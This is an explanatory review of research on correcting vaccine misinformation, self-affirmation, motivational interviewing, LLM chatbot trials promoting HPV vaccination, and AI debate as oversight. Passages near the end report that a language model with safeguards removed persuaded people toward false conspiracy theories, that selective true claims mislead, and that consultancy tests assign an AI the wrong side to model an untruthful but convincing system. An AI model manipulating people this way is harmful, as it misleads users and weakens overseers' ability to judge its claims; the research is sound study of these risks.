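Porter, Velez and Wood (2023) tested corrections on a much larger scale in *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*. In the summer of 2021, they ran the same experiment with 10,600 people in Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa and the United States. Everyone answered questions about three false claims. In every country, two of the claims were that the Gates Foundation would profit from the vaccines and that some of the vaccines alter human DNA. The third was one circulating in the participant's own country, such as a French rumor that vaccinated people were more contagious.

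For each claim, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to see nothing, the misinformation alone, or the misinformation followed by a correction from a professional fact-checking organization. Participants then rated the claim's accuracy on a 4-point scale.

Seeing the misinformation made beliefs less accurate by 0.09 points. Corrections improved accuracy by 0.16 points, apparently compared with seeing only the misinformation. That is about what would happen if one person in six moved by one point. In the seven countries with a later survey, people who saw both the misinformation and a correction were still 0.08 points more accurate than people who saw neither, so the corrections more than offset the misinformation's effect.

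The third of participants who were most skeptical of vaccines learned the least from the corrections. They may have reacted defensively, or they may have had stronger prior beliefs that made a short article from a fact-checker less convincing. The misinformation had no detectable effect on them, perhaps because they had already heard most of it.

Porter and colleagues also looked for backfire in 1,920 analyses of the two international claims, varying the countries, subgroups and statistical adjustments. Corrections made beliefs significantly less accurate in 24 of these analyses, or about 1 percent. That is hardly more than one would expect by chance, although the comparison is imprecise because the analyses share much of the same data. Porter and colleagues cite a 2021 randomized trial by Steffens and colleagues as another case in which correcting vaccine myths did not backfire.

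The corrections had no detectable effect on people's intention to get vaccinated. But this result is less informative than the size of the study suggests, because the researchers asked about intention only after the first of the three claims and were interested in people who had not yet had a vaccine. The experiment could not reliably detect effects smaller than 0.27 standard deviations in either direction. An effect of that size would change the share of a group agreeing to a vaccine from 50 percent to about 61 or 39 percent.

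The drop among the least favorable parents in 2014, from 70 to 45 percent, converts to roughly 0.65 standard deviations. The COVID-19 experiment should have detected a drop that large among unvaccinated people in general. A drop confined to the most skeptical of them would have been harder to detect.

The evidence on broader attitudes toward vaccines is stronger. The experiment could detect a change as small as 0.055 standard deviations, and it found none. Believing that vaccines do not alter DNA apparently did very little to improve people's attitudes toward vaccines.

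When Porter and colleagues surveyed people again two weeks later in seven of the countries, the gain in accuracy had shrunk from 0.08 to 0.03 points, about 39 percent of its original size. The remaining gain could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). In 2022, Carey, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues had described the effects of COVID-19 fact-checks in the United States, Great Britain and Canada as "ephemeral".

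A correction that wears off has not backfired. If belief in a myth falls from 40 to 30 percent and then returns to 40, the correction was useless in the long run but did no harm. According to Ecker and colleagues, many reported familiarity backfire effects were only this kind of return. Researchers can distinguish a return from a backfire by surveying a control group at the same time.

The experiment did not record whether anyone got vaccinated. It also made people look at corrections they might have scrolled past at home, so the effect on beliefs is probably larger than it would be in everyday life.

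### Where harm may still occur

Nyhan's own view seems to have changed with the evidence. He and Reifler worked with Porter and Wood on *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, a study in which fact-checks of political claims made people's beliefs more accurate without changing their opinion of the candidate. In 2021, he published *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, which Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite for what they call the current consensus, that backfire occurs only in limited circumstances.

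Recent reviewers have reached similar conclusions about corrections but worry about other side effects. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of ways to deal with false health information, describes two earlier reviews that found no risk of backfire. It also cites Hoes and colleagues, who found that fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation can make people more suspicious of all information, including true information. Other researchers have found that warnings may do more harm than good among people who had never encountered the misinformation.

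A study that measures only belief in the myth can easily miss general suspicion. A parent who trusts all information a little less might become less certain both that vaccines cause autism and that her child needs a vaccine. This would match the result of the 2014 trial, but that explanation is only a guess, because the trial did not measure parents' trust in other information.

Messages that don't correct anything can also lower people's intention to vaccinate. *Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent* reports a recent experiment in Kazakhstan in which 76 percent of parents in the control group intended to vaccinate. The share was about 6 or 7 percentage points lower among parents who saw an endorsement from the president, the country's chief Muslim cleric or its chief sanitary doctor, although the difference for the doctor could more easily be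 due to chance.

This was a backfire effect, but its cause is unclear. All three endorsements had similar effects, perhaps because parents resented pressure from any authority. Or the control group may have happened to include unusually willing parents, which would make all three endorsements look harmful.

### Backfire, no effect and corrected beliefs

The full title of the student experiment calls its three messages failures, but the myths-and-facts message made some beliefs worse, while the charts made no clear difference. Treating these results as the same makes corrections seem more dangerous than they are. The opposite mistake is to call a correction successful because people believe the myth less, when its purpose was to get them vaccinated.

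The main studies have little in common when belief and intention are considered separately. Each row compares people who saw a correction of false vaccine claims with a comparison group.

| Study | Belief in false claims | Intention to vaccinate |
|---|---|---|
| The 2014 autism trial | Lower | Lower, mainly among the least favorable third |
| *Misinformation lingers in memory* | Higher after a week | Lower after a week |
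| Pluviano and colleagues | Higher after a week | No clear difference |
| Ecker and colleagues | Lower right after reading | No clear difference |
| Porter and colleagues | Lower | No clear difference |

The two largest later studies both found that corrections reduced false beliefs without detectably changing intention to vaccinate, which is the most likely result of a brief correction. The two studies that found stronger false beliefs after a correction had 180 participants in total, and the larger one did not replicate.

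A study that finds "no clear difference" may have tested a correction that does nothing or one whose effect is too small for the study to detect. To tell these apart, researchers must look at the range of effects consistent with the data. A health agency might not care about a change of 1 percentage point in a survey of 500 people, but among a million parents it would affect 10,000 families.

Many people who accept a correction already intend to vaccinate, so their plans don't need to change. Others may have hesitated for reasons other than the myth, as Nyhan and Reifler suspected. Porter and colleagues suggest that people may accept a fact partly because they don't care enough to dispute it, and that directional motives may be stronger when people are deciding what to do.

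Health agencies care about intentions mainly because they may lead to vaccinations. The Vermont study by Clayton and colleagues found no measurable change in intentions or vaccinations. Ecker and colleagues suspect that changing what people do may take more than one brief message.

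## What makes people less defensive?

If people resist a message because it threatens them, making the threat easier to bear may help more than rewording the message. Psychologists have mostly tried to do this with self-affirmation exercises, such as having people write about a part of their lives they value.

The idea comes from a theory that the psychologist Claude Steele published in 1988. He proposed that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, and that when one part of this self-image is threatened, they can compensate by strengthening another. A heavy coffee drinker who reads that caffeine may be harming her has to wonder whether she is as sensible as she thought. She could protect her self-image by finding fault with the study. According to Steele, she could also protect it by remembering that she is a loyal friend, because someone who is sure of her worth can accept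 that she has a bad habit. Thinking about friendship teaches her nothing about caffeine, so if it changes how she judges the study, new information about coffee cannot be the reason.

*Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self?* (Sherman, Nelson and Steele, 2000) used a typical version of the exercise. Students ranked 11 values and personal characteristics, such as creativity, athletics, and relations with friends and family. Each then opened a sealed envelope containing a writing task, so that the experimenter would not know which task they had. The affirmation group wrote for five minutes about why their top choice mattered to them and a time when it had been particularly important. The control group wrote about why their ninth choice might matter to the average student.

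Other self-affirmation exercises ask about good deeds. Reed and Aspinwall (1998), in *Self-affirmation reduces biased processing of health-risk information*, tested one with 66 college women who consumed either a lot of caffeine or a little. The ten questions in their *Affirmation Measures* include "Have you ever been considerate of another person's feelings?", and anyone who answers yes has to give an example. The control group gave opinions on questions such as whether chocolate is the best flavor of ice cream.

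The women then received information for and against a link between caffeine and fibrocystic disease. Among heavy caffeine users, those who had recalled their own kindness turned more quickly to the evidence of a risk. But the exercise did not strengthen their intention to cut down, and a week later it had not changed how much they consumed.

### Caffeine and HIV

Sherman and colleagues got much larger effects. They had 60 women at Stanford University, 28 of whom drank coffee, read the more threatening of the two caffeine articles that Liberman and Chaiken had used. After reading it, each woman filled in a questionnaire about her most or least important value. The researchers then asked whether she agreed that caffeine was linked to the disease and how important it was for women to cut down. Her average answer, on a scale from 1 to 9, measured how much she accepted the article.

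| | Least important value | Most important value |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee drinkers | 4.15 | 7.23 |
| Other women | 6.22 | 5.81 |

Coffee drinkers who did not receive the affirmation accepted the article less than the other women did, as in the earlier caffeine experiments, but those who received it accepted the article more than the other women did. The affirmed coffee drinkers also expected to cut down on caffeine much more than the unaffirmed coffee drinkers did (6.10 compared with 2.73).

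The women did the exercise after they had finished reading, so it cannot have affected how carefully they read. When they listed their thoughts about the article, all four groups were about equally negative. The affirmed coffee drinkers apparently had as many objections as the others but gave them less weight.

By a rough calculation from the published statistics, affirmation raised coffee drinkers' acceptance by about 2.2 standard deviations. A short questionnaire about, say, religion or art is unlikely to have such a large effect reliably, and with only about 14 coffee drinkers in each group, the experiment could easily have overestimated it.

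The second experiment concerned HIV. Educational videos about AIDS can have the wrong effect on the people who need them most. In a 1996 study by Morris and Swann, a video made students who had never had sex think they were at greater risk, but made sexually experienced students think they were at less risk, compared with similar students who had not seen it.

Sherman and colleagues recruited 61 students who had had sex. The students did the five-minute writing exercise and then watched a 12-minute video in which young people with AIDS described how they had become infected. Afterward, the experimenter paid each student $3 and offered them condoms for 10 cents each and free brochures. Half of the affirmed students bought condoms, compared with a quarter of the others, and 78 percent of the affirmed students took a brochure, compared with 54 percent of the others.

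These results are unusually valuable because they measure actions instead of ratings, but only 23 people bought condoms, and chance could nearly explain both differences. The groups may also have differed from the start. After the video, the affirmed students rated their risk of HIV at 3.97 out of 9 on average, and the others rated theirs at 2.71. In a survey before the experiment, their ratings were 3.16 and 2.48, so about half of the later difference already existed. The researchers adjusted for how worried students had been about past exposure to HIV, but apparently not for this earlier rating of risk. Students who already felt more at risk might have bought more condoms anyway.

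### Why it matters who changes

If writing about a cherished value reduces defensiveness, it should have a large effect on people the message threatens and little effect on everyone else. If it simply makes people more agreeable, they should accept any message more readily, whether or not it threatens them. The most informative result is therefore the difference in effect between threatened and unthreatened people. The caffeine experiment fit the defensiveness explanation, since affirmation made no clear difference to women who did not drink coffee. The HIV experiment could not make this comparison because everyone who took part was sexually active.

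Harris and Napper (2005), in *Self-affirmation and the biased processing of threatening health-risk information*, looked for the same pattern in 82 young female students in Britain who read about alcohol and breast cancer. Of these students, 36 drank more than the recommended limit of 14 units a week, about seven pints of beer. The students wrote about either their most or least important value, then read a leaflet that accurately reported research finding that one drink a day raises a woman's chance of breast cancer by about 6 percent. Only 16 had heard of the link before.

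The researchers asked each woman how likely she was to get breast cancer because of her current drinking, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average answers were:

| | Right after reading | A week later | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier drinkers, affirmed | 4.67 | 4.33 | 4.53 |
| Heavier drinkers, not affirmed | 3.28 | 3.17 | 3.19 |
| Lighter drinkers, affirmed | 2.82 | 3.43 | 3.00 |
| Lighter drinkers, not affirmed | 2.75 | 3.46 | 3.21 |

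Affirmation raised only the heavier drinkers' estimates, and the difference was still there a month later. The affirmed heavier drinkers also found the leaflet more upsetting, so the exercise evidently did not work by keeping them calm. Their intention to cut down was stronger, at 3.44 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.64 among heavier drinkers who were not affirmed.

Self-affirmation had no effect on how strongly the women believed that alcohol causes breast cancer or how good they thought the evidence was. Heavier drinkers who had not self-affirmed believed in the link as much right after reading as those who had, but they were less inclined to apply it to themselves. Their response was closer to cognitive reappraisal than to the response of the coffee drinkers who had criticized the evidence.

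Greater attention could explain some of this. A woman who reads the leaflet closely will learn that her risk depends on how much she drinks. If writing about their values made all the women read more closely, the heavier drinkers would raise their estimates and the lighter drinkers would have little reason to. But the affirmed heavier drinkers also gave higher estimates for the average student, and they still thought their own risk was lower than hers.

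The exercise did not change what the women did. A month later, heavier drinkers in both groups were drinking about 21 units a week.

### Combining the experiments

*The impact of self-affirmation*, a review by Harris and Epton (2010), called the evidence encouraging but said researchers still had much to learn about how self-affirmation works and where it fails. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change*, by Epton and colleagues (2015), later combined 144 experimental tests and estimated the effects on acceptance, intention and behavior separately.

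| Outcome | Tests | Participants | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the message | 34 | 3,433 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Intending to change | 64 | 5,564 | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Behavior | 46 | 2,715 | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.44 |

All three effects are small. An effect of 0.17 means that the average affirmed person is more accepting of the message than about 57 percent of unaffirmed people. The effect on coffee drinkers in the Stanford experiment was roughly 13 times as large.

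Strangely, the largest effect is on behavior. If self-affirmation leads people to accept a warning, then to intend to change, and finally to change, the effect should shrink at each step, because some people who accept a warning never act on it. The effect on behavior may look larger because the behavior tests were smaller, with an average of 59 participants compared with 101 for acceptance. Small experiments produce more extreme results by chance, and researchers may be more likely to publish the impressive ones. The exercise may also affect behavior in some way that questions about intentions do not capture. In a second meta-analysis from the same year, *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages* (2015), the size of the effect on intention did not predict the size of the effect on behavior.

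*The impact of self-affirmation on defensive processing of health messages* (He, 2016), a University of Minnesota dissertation, challenges the theory more directly. It combined 55 studies with 10,611 participants. Self-affirmation had small positive effects on several outcomes, including behavior and how likely people thought they were to get the disease (both 0.25). But self-affirmation worked best among people to whom the message was least relevant. The two most common exercises, which ask about values and desirable traits, were not effective among people to whom the message was highly relevant.

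This is the opposite of what Harris and Napper found. If it is right, the exercise may make people more agreeable or attentive without helping those who feel threatened very much.

There are good reasons not to accept this conclusion yet. He compared groups of studies that differed in many ways besides relevance, such as the exercise, the disease and how researchers measured the outcome. Experiments that give high-risk and low-risk people the same message avoid this problem. The dissertation also contains at least one error, because two of its figures for intention contradict each other. The confidence interval, from −0.46 to 0.95, easily includes zero and so is consistent with no effect, but the p-value of 0.001 would be strong evidence of an effect.

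The experiments that support the theory are also weak because they were small. The caffeine and alcohol studies had fewer than 20 people in most of their groups, and a difference between two effects is harder to estimate than either effect alone. Researchers could settle the question by fixing the analysis in advance and giving the same message to a few thousand people at high and low risk.

### When the exercise works

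Later researchers have tended to assume that self-affirmation works only under certain conditions. *Reconceptualizing Self-Affirmation With the Trigger and Channel Framework* (2019) proposes that it changes behavior when people feel threatened, have the resources to change, and do the exercise at the right time relative to both. For example, a smoker might benefit from writing about her family just before reading a warning that included a clinic's phone number. The exercise might do nothing if she did it a month earlier or if the warning didn't include the number. This could help explain why the heavier drinkers accepted their risk without drinking less, although their leaflet did include helpline numbers.

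The type of exercise may also matter. In He's dissertation, exercises about desirable traits did more to make a message convincing than exercises about values did, although this comparison was also between different studies.

Culture may also affect how defensive people are. In *Message framing and defensive processing* (2010), European Americans were less persuaded by safer-sex messages about consequences for themselves than by messages about consequences for their relationships. Asian Americans showed no such difference. Affirmation removed the difference among European Americans, which suggests they had been responding defensively to the messages about themselves.

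The effect of self-affirmation may also depend on how people see health advice or their own health. *Health messaging to individuals who perceive ambiguity in health communications* (2015) found that, among 247 women who drank alcohol, affirmation increased acceptance of an article about breast cancer in those who considered cancer prevention advice relatively ambiguous. Ferrer, Cerully and colleagues found that people who were focused on preventing disease benefited more from affirmation (*Greater benefit of self-affirmation for prevention-focused individuals prior to threatening health messages*).

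Each of these conditions is plausible, but researchers who test enough of them will, by chance, find some that seem to matter. A trial with heavy drinkers had mixed results. In *Self-Affirmation-Based Enhancement of Risks/Harms-Feedback (SABER-F)*, Kamboj, Curran and colleagues (2017) found that affirmed men were less defensive about information on the harms of alcohol, while affirmed women had a weaker intention to cut down. The exercise did not change how much the men or the women drank.

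### Getting people to look at their results

Self-affirmation may also make people more willing to learn about their health risks. In 2012, the psychologists Jennifer Howell and James Shepperd published three experiments in which people filled in an online questionnaire about their risk of an invented disease, then chose whether to see the result. Those who had done an affirmation exercise were less likely to decline.

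The other two experiments tested reasons for avoidance. People usually avoid a result more if it might oblige them to do something unpleasant or if the disease has no treatment. Affirmation removed the extra avoidance in both cases. The affirmation exercise did not make the disease more treatable or the obligation lighter, so this finding fits the idea that such people are protecting themselves.

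An online risk score for an unfamiliar disease is much less threatening than a genetic test for Huntington's. The exercise also wouldn't help people who don't get their results because they would have to travel too far, such as many of the people in Malawi who collected their HIV results once Thornton paid them to.

### Thinking about the consequences again

Block and Williams suggested that people at risk "freeze" on threatening information, meaning that they settle on a judgment early and stop reconsidering it. These people think the danger is less severe, and they are less confident that changing their habits would work and that they could manage it. Block and Williams asked them to think again about the consequences of consuming caffeine in one experiment and olestra, a fat substitute, in another. This method, which does not involve people's values, made them less defensive and the messages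 more persuasive.

This seems to contradict Ditto and colleagues, who found that people accepted unwelcome news more easily when they were too busy to think about it. The difference may be in what people think about. Left to herself, a coffee drinker might spend five more minutes looking for flaws in the study. She has less opportunity to do that if someone asks her to imagine what would happen if the study were right. But imagining a harm in detail can make it seem more likely than the evidence warrants, much as the story of a baby with measles led parents to expect more side effects from the vaccine.

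### Talking with hesitant parents

In motivational interviewing, a counselor helps a person work out her own reasons for changing. Psychologists developed it for people with drinking problems. A nurse using it with a mother who is hesitant about vaccines would ask what she has heard about them, repeat her concerns to check that she has understood them, and ask permission before offering information. The mother makes the decision herself, so she has less to resist than if the nurse told her all children must be vaccinated.

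In Quebec, the pediatrician Arnaud Gagneur and his colleagues offered conversations of this kind to parents in a maternity ward shortly after a birth. They reported in 2018 that the share of babies up to date with their vaccines at seven months was about 7 percentage points higher when parents had been offered the conversation than when they had not. In later work, they found that parents were less hesitant and more willing to vaccinate just after the conversation than just before it.

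The vaccination records are better evidence than intentions because they show what parents did. It is less clear that the conversations worked by reducing defensiveness. They also gave parents information, a chance to ask questions and a professional's attention while they were thinking about their baby's health. Most of the parents were not firm opponents of vaccination, and some may only have needed to know when to make the first appointment. Comparing these conversations with ones of the same length that only present the facts would help show what the interviewing style adds.

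A writing exercise costs almost nothing, and people can do it before reading any leaflet. But its average effect on acceptance is small, and the best evidence that the effect lasts comes from a few dozen students whose risk estimates stayed higher for a month. Motivational interviewing requires a trained person and a separate conversation with each family, though a gain of 7 percentage points in vaccinations could easily justify that effort. Telling people in a frightening message that a protective action works may be cheaper than either method.

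### Less resistance to a false message

The caffeine article that the Stanford women read was false. In the debriefing, Sherman and colleagues stressed this and explained that research on caffeine and breast cancer was inconclusive and contradictory. By that standard, the unaffirmed coffee drinkers, who may have doubted the article for a bad reason, were still closer to the truth than the affirmed ones, who believed it and planned to change their habits.

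Steele theorized that self-affirming thoughts should make it "easier to be objective about other, self-threatening information". An objective reader would reject a poor study as well as accept a good one. Most of the experiments cannot show whether self-affirmation makes people more objective, because their measure of success was greater acceptance.

One experiment suggests that affirmation can make people less objective. Klein and colleagues gave students unwelcome information about how their risks of heart disease and alcohol poisoning compared with other people's. The affirmed students' estimates of their risk depended less on their actual risk factors, and their estimates for heart disease depended partly on self-esteem. These students seem to have taken feeling good about themselves as a reason to think they were healthy.

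Doctors can use these methods to help patients accept accurate warnings, but a company could also put the same five-minute writing exercise before an alarming advertisement for a useless supplement. Researchers could test whether affirmed readers can distinguish sound warnings from unsound ones by giving some readers a sound warning and others a warning based on a badly flawed study, then comparing how readily each group accepts what it read.

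## Can an AI system persuade vaccine-hesitant people?

A chatbot costs much less than motivational interviewing by a trained person and, unlike a leaflet, can respond to a parent's particular worry. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to reply in ordinary language.

This idea looked promising when Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, that people believed a conspiracy theory less after discussing it with a language model. The effect was still there two months later. Researchers have since run trials of similar conversations about vaccines, mostly the one against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer.

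### The chatbot and the leaflet

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Each had a child old enough for the vaccine who, as far as the parent knew, had not had it. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

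About a week later, a quarter of the parents saw no message. Another quarter spent at least three minutes reading their own government's material on HPV. The rest spent at least three minutes chatting with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to persuade parents to vaccinate and correct their mistakes, and had told it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. It wrote in its usual style for half of these parents and limited each reply to three sentences for the other half.

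The table shows how many points higher each group's intention was than that of parents who saw no message.

| | Right after | 15 days later | 45 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Chatbot, short replies | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

The government material did at least as well as the chatbot, and right after the intervention it did clearly better than the chatbot with short replies. The trial would have looked like a success for AI if it had compared the chatbot only with no message.

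Sehgal and colleagues also concluded that only the government material had a lasting effect, but this conclusion is less certain. At 45 days, the confidence interval for the usual chatbot's effect ran from −0.05 to 7.5 points, barely including zero. The effects of that chatbot and the government material differed by 2.2 points, which chance could easily explain.

A larger trial from October 2025 had a similar result. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* involved 7,368 Americans who had unvaccinated children or no children yet and rated their intention to vaccinate below 75 out of 100. Some discussed the vaccine with GPT-4 Turbo, some read a CDC brochure, and some chatted with the model about an unrelated topic. Compared with the unrelated chat, the vaccine conversation raised intentions by 9.7 points for sons and 7.7 for daughters. The brochure raised them by 8.0 and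 5.5 points, and the differences between the conversation and the brochure could be due to chance. Increases of more than 30 points were more common after the conversation, but the researchers did not plan this comparison in advance.

In an earlier American trial, which Sehgal and colleagues describe, a GPT-4 chatbot worked better than a CDC brochure, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot.

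Research on political persuasion suggests why a leaflet can be as persuasive as an AI system. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy issues by text with AI models or with humans, including champion debaters. The models were more persuasive than every group of humans, but they also wrote far more, at 294 words per message compared with 54 for the debaters. Their advantage disappeared when the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Groups of persuaders that made more factual claims per conversation also changed people's opinions more.

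If the amount of information is what matters, a 600-word leaflet has plenty of it. That explanation would also fit the weaker immediate result for the chatbot with short replies, which wrote 373 words per conversation, compared with 821 in the usual style. But the trial changed both style and length, so the number of facts may not be the reason for the weaker result.

All the HPV trials used GPT-4 or closely related models. Hackenburg and colleagues used some newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but the average change in opinion still fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later.

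### Appointments and vaccinations

The strongest evidence that a chatbot can affect what parents do comes from China. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 middle school classes to either two weeks of access to a chatbot or the usual local promotion of the HPV vaccine. The chatbot combined GPT-4 with a database of information from Chinese health authorities. The analysis covered 2,671 parents of unvaccinated girls.

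After two weeks, 7.1 percent of parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8 percent in the comparison group. Most of these parents had only booked an appointment, and the bookings were self-reported. Official records showed that 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the comparison group had received the vaccine.

As with the vouchers for HIV results in Malawi, the trial may mostly have prompted people who had no strong objection. The chatbot does not seem to have worked by changing the minds of hesitant parents. About three-quarters of the parents were already willing to vaccinate their daughters, and willingness fell slightly in both groups. Parents with the chatbot became a little better at recognizing false rumors about the vaccine, but their confidence in it did not clearly rise more than the other parents' did. Nearly half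 of the parents with the chatbot consulted a health professional about vaccination, compared with 18 percent of the others. The researchers also sent parents the link every four days, and those reminders could have had some effect without any conversation.

Families in this trial had to pay for an expensive vaccine themselves, and the version most of them preferred was scarce, with waits that could exceed half a year. A chatbot cannot remove those obstacles, so its effect might be larger where the vaccine is free and available. It could also be smaller there, because more of the willing parents would already have vaccinated.

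Sehgal and colleagues found no clear increase in vaccination, but their trial could easily have missed one. Only 82 parents across the four groups reported that their child had been vaccinated by day 45. The odds of a reported vaccination were 1.7 times as high with the usual chatbot as with no message, but the confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 3.3, so the chatbot may have made no difference or may have tripled the odds.

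### Did the most hostile parents change their minds?

Defensiveness should make parents harder to persuade, but so can strong doubts they already hold. Suppose that a chatbot gives two mothers evidence that is three times as likely if a vaccine is safe as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, a mother who thought the vaccine had a 50 percent chance of being safe should raise her estimate to 75 percent. A mother who started at 5 percent should rise only to about 14 percent, a change of 9 points instead of 25, even if she doesn't resist the evidence at all. A fall in her estimate would be a better sign of defensiveness, since this evidence should raise it.

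In both trials that compared a chatbot with official material, parents on average moved toward vaccinating. These parents had not firmly intended to vaccinate, so the results are evidence against the idea that arguing with hesitant parents generally backfires. But the averages don't rule out that a minority moved the other way.

Sehgal and colleagues tested whether the effects depended on any of 13 characteristics, including politics, trust in AI and whether the parents themselves had been vaccinated against COVID-19. None made a clear difference. About half of the parents had not had a COVID-19 vaccine, so this is some evidence that people who had refused a vaccine could still be persuaded. However, the 13 characteristics did not include the two most relevant: how likely parents had been to vaccinate against HPV and how they scored on a vaccine hesitancy questionnaire.

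The intention scale was also poorly suited to finding a backfire effect, because a parent who rates their likelihood of vaccinating at 0 cannot give a lower answer after a conversation that annoys them. Many parents must have started near the bottom, because the average was 27 and the standard deviation was 34. The hesitancy questionnaire left more room for change in both directions, but none of the messages clearly changed parents' average score on it.

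Some of the most hostile parents may also have left before anyone could measure their reaction. In the two chatbot groups, 39 and 33 parents began the second survey but never answered the main question, compared with 11 in the group that saw no message and 9 in the group that read the government material. Across the whole trial, the parents with missing answers had been slightly more hesitant at the start. They may have been avoiding an argument, or found the chat slow or tedious. Missing answers cannot explain the average result, because the gain would still have been about 10 points if none of the 62 parents with missing answers in the usual chatbot group had changed their minds.

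A trial from August and September 2025 is a closer test because it recruited American parents who were hesitant about the MMR vaccine, which the 2014 trial also studied. *Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* reports that their intention to vaccinate rose. In the 2014 trial, a written correction lowered intention among the parents least favorable to vaccines. Besides using AI, the newer approach differed in format, with a briefing followed by questions in the style of motivational interviewing.

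Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 percent of people who initially disagreed with a policy supported it after talking with an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with the various groups of humans. Some people near the middle of the scale would have switched sides by chance, but that should have happened about equally often with both kinds of partner, so the AI did persuade some opponents. However, a British policy issue rarely threatens a person's health or her belief that she is a good parent, and the researchers caution that the results may differ for compliance with public health policy.

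Another limitation is that nearly all these people had volunteered for paid online surveys. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence* describes a planned trial of a chatbot in Baltimore clinics, including pediatricians' offices. This trial may reach parents who would never join such a survey. It will be more informative about defensiveness if the researchers compare the chatbot with another message at each level of parental hesitancy.

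### Persuasion is not accuracy

The chatbots in the HPV trials appear to have been accurate. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, a clinician checked 50 of GPT-4o's more factual replies and found no errors. In the trial with GPT-4 Turbo, a different AI model checked all 15,559 of the chatbot's claims and flagged 0.4 percent, about 60, as medically inaccurate.

But the researchers had the chatbots argue for the vaccine, which is the side the evidence supports. The results therefore cannot show whether parents were responding to the truth of the arguments or whether a chatbot arguing against the vaccine would have moved them just as far.

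*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on whether a language model could strengthen or weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Participants named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. A fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. The table gives the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in three of the experiments, which had between 814 and 1,092 participants each.

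| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at strengthening belief in a mostly false theory as at weakening it. Participants rated its arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory. Truth still had some advantage, because the model with its safeguards removed produced belief changes of 40 points or more about twice as often when it argued against the theory as when it argued for it. After a second conversation corrected the model's false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start.

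Telling the model to be accurate cut how much it increased belief in conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, but hardly changed how much it reduced belief in them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. These safeguards depend on whoever builds or instructs the system, so they don't protect against someone who wants to mislead.

Even the model instructed to be accurate moved people toward theories that were mostly false, although only 6 percent of the claims it made in support of those theories were clearly false. True statements can mislead when they are chosen selectively. A chatbot could truthfully tell a mother that some girls have fallen ill in the weeks after an HPV shot, and leave out how many girls of the same age fall ill without one. Checking each claim separately would not catch the omission. Raters may also disagree about what is misleading.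 In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI raters agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category.

Listeners do not seem good at catching outright errors. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as closely as accurate ones were.

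If a chatbot convinces 40 percent of listeners when its side is right and 40 percent when its side is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the fact that a listener is convinced is no evidence that the chatbot is right. If a requirement to be accurate lowers the share convinced when its side is wrong to 15 percent, the ratio rises to about 2.7, and being convinced becomes modest evidence that the chatbot is right.

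These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for medical claims. None of the HPV trials had a chatbot argue against vaccination, and such a trial would be hard to justify because it would give parents false reasons to leave a child unprotected. Parents may be harder to mislead about vaccines than about an obscure conspiracy, since many have a doctor they can ask, but they may be easier to mislead if the false claim is one they already fear. Either way, a parent who talks with a single chatbot gets only the information it selects, whereas in an AI debate a second system could supply what the first left out.

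## How well do lay judges with strong beliefs decide between two AI debaters?

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Developers often train a language model by having people rate its answers and adjusting it to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. This works only if the raters can recognize mistakes. Someone who knows little about immunology might give a high rating to a confident, well-written answer that is wrong, and training would then make such answers more common.

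In an AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, often a lay judge without expert knowledge, who decides whether a claim is true. The hope is that telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one. For example, if one system misleads a mother by mentioning girls who fell ill after an HPV shot, the other can point out how often girls who didn't get the shot fall ill. She doesn't need to know this beforehand, only to see that it answers the point.

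Researchers test whether the second AI debater helps by comparing debate with AI consultancy, in which a single AI argues an assigned side to the judge. They usually assign the consultant the wrong side half the time. This represents a pessimistic case in which training has made the AI convincing without making it truthful.

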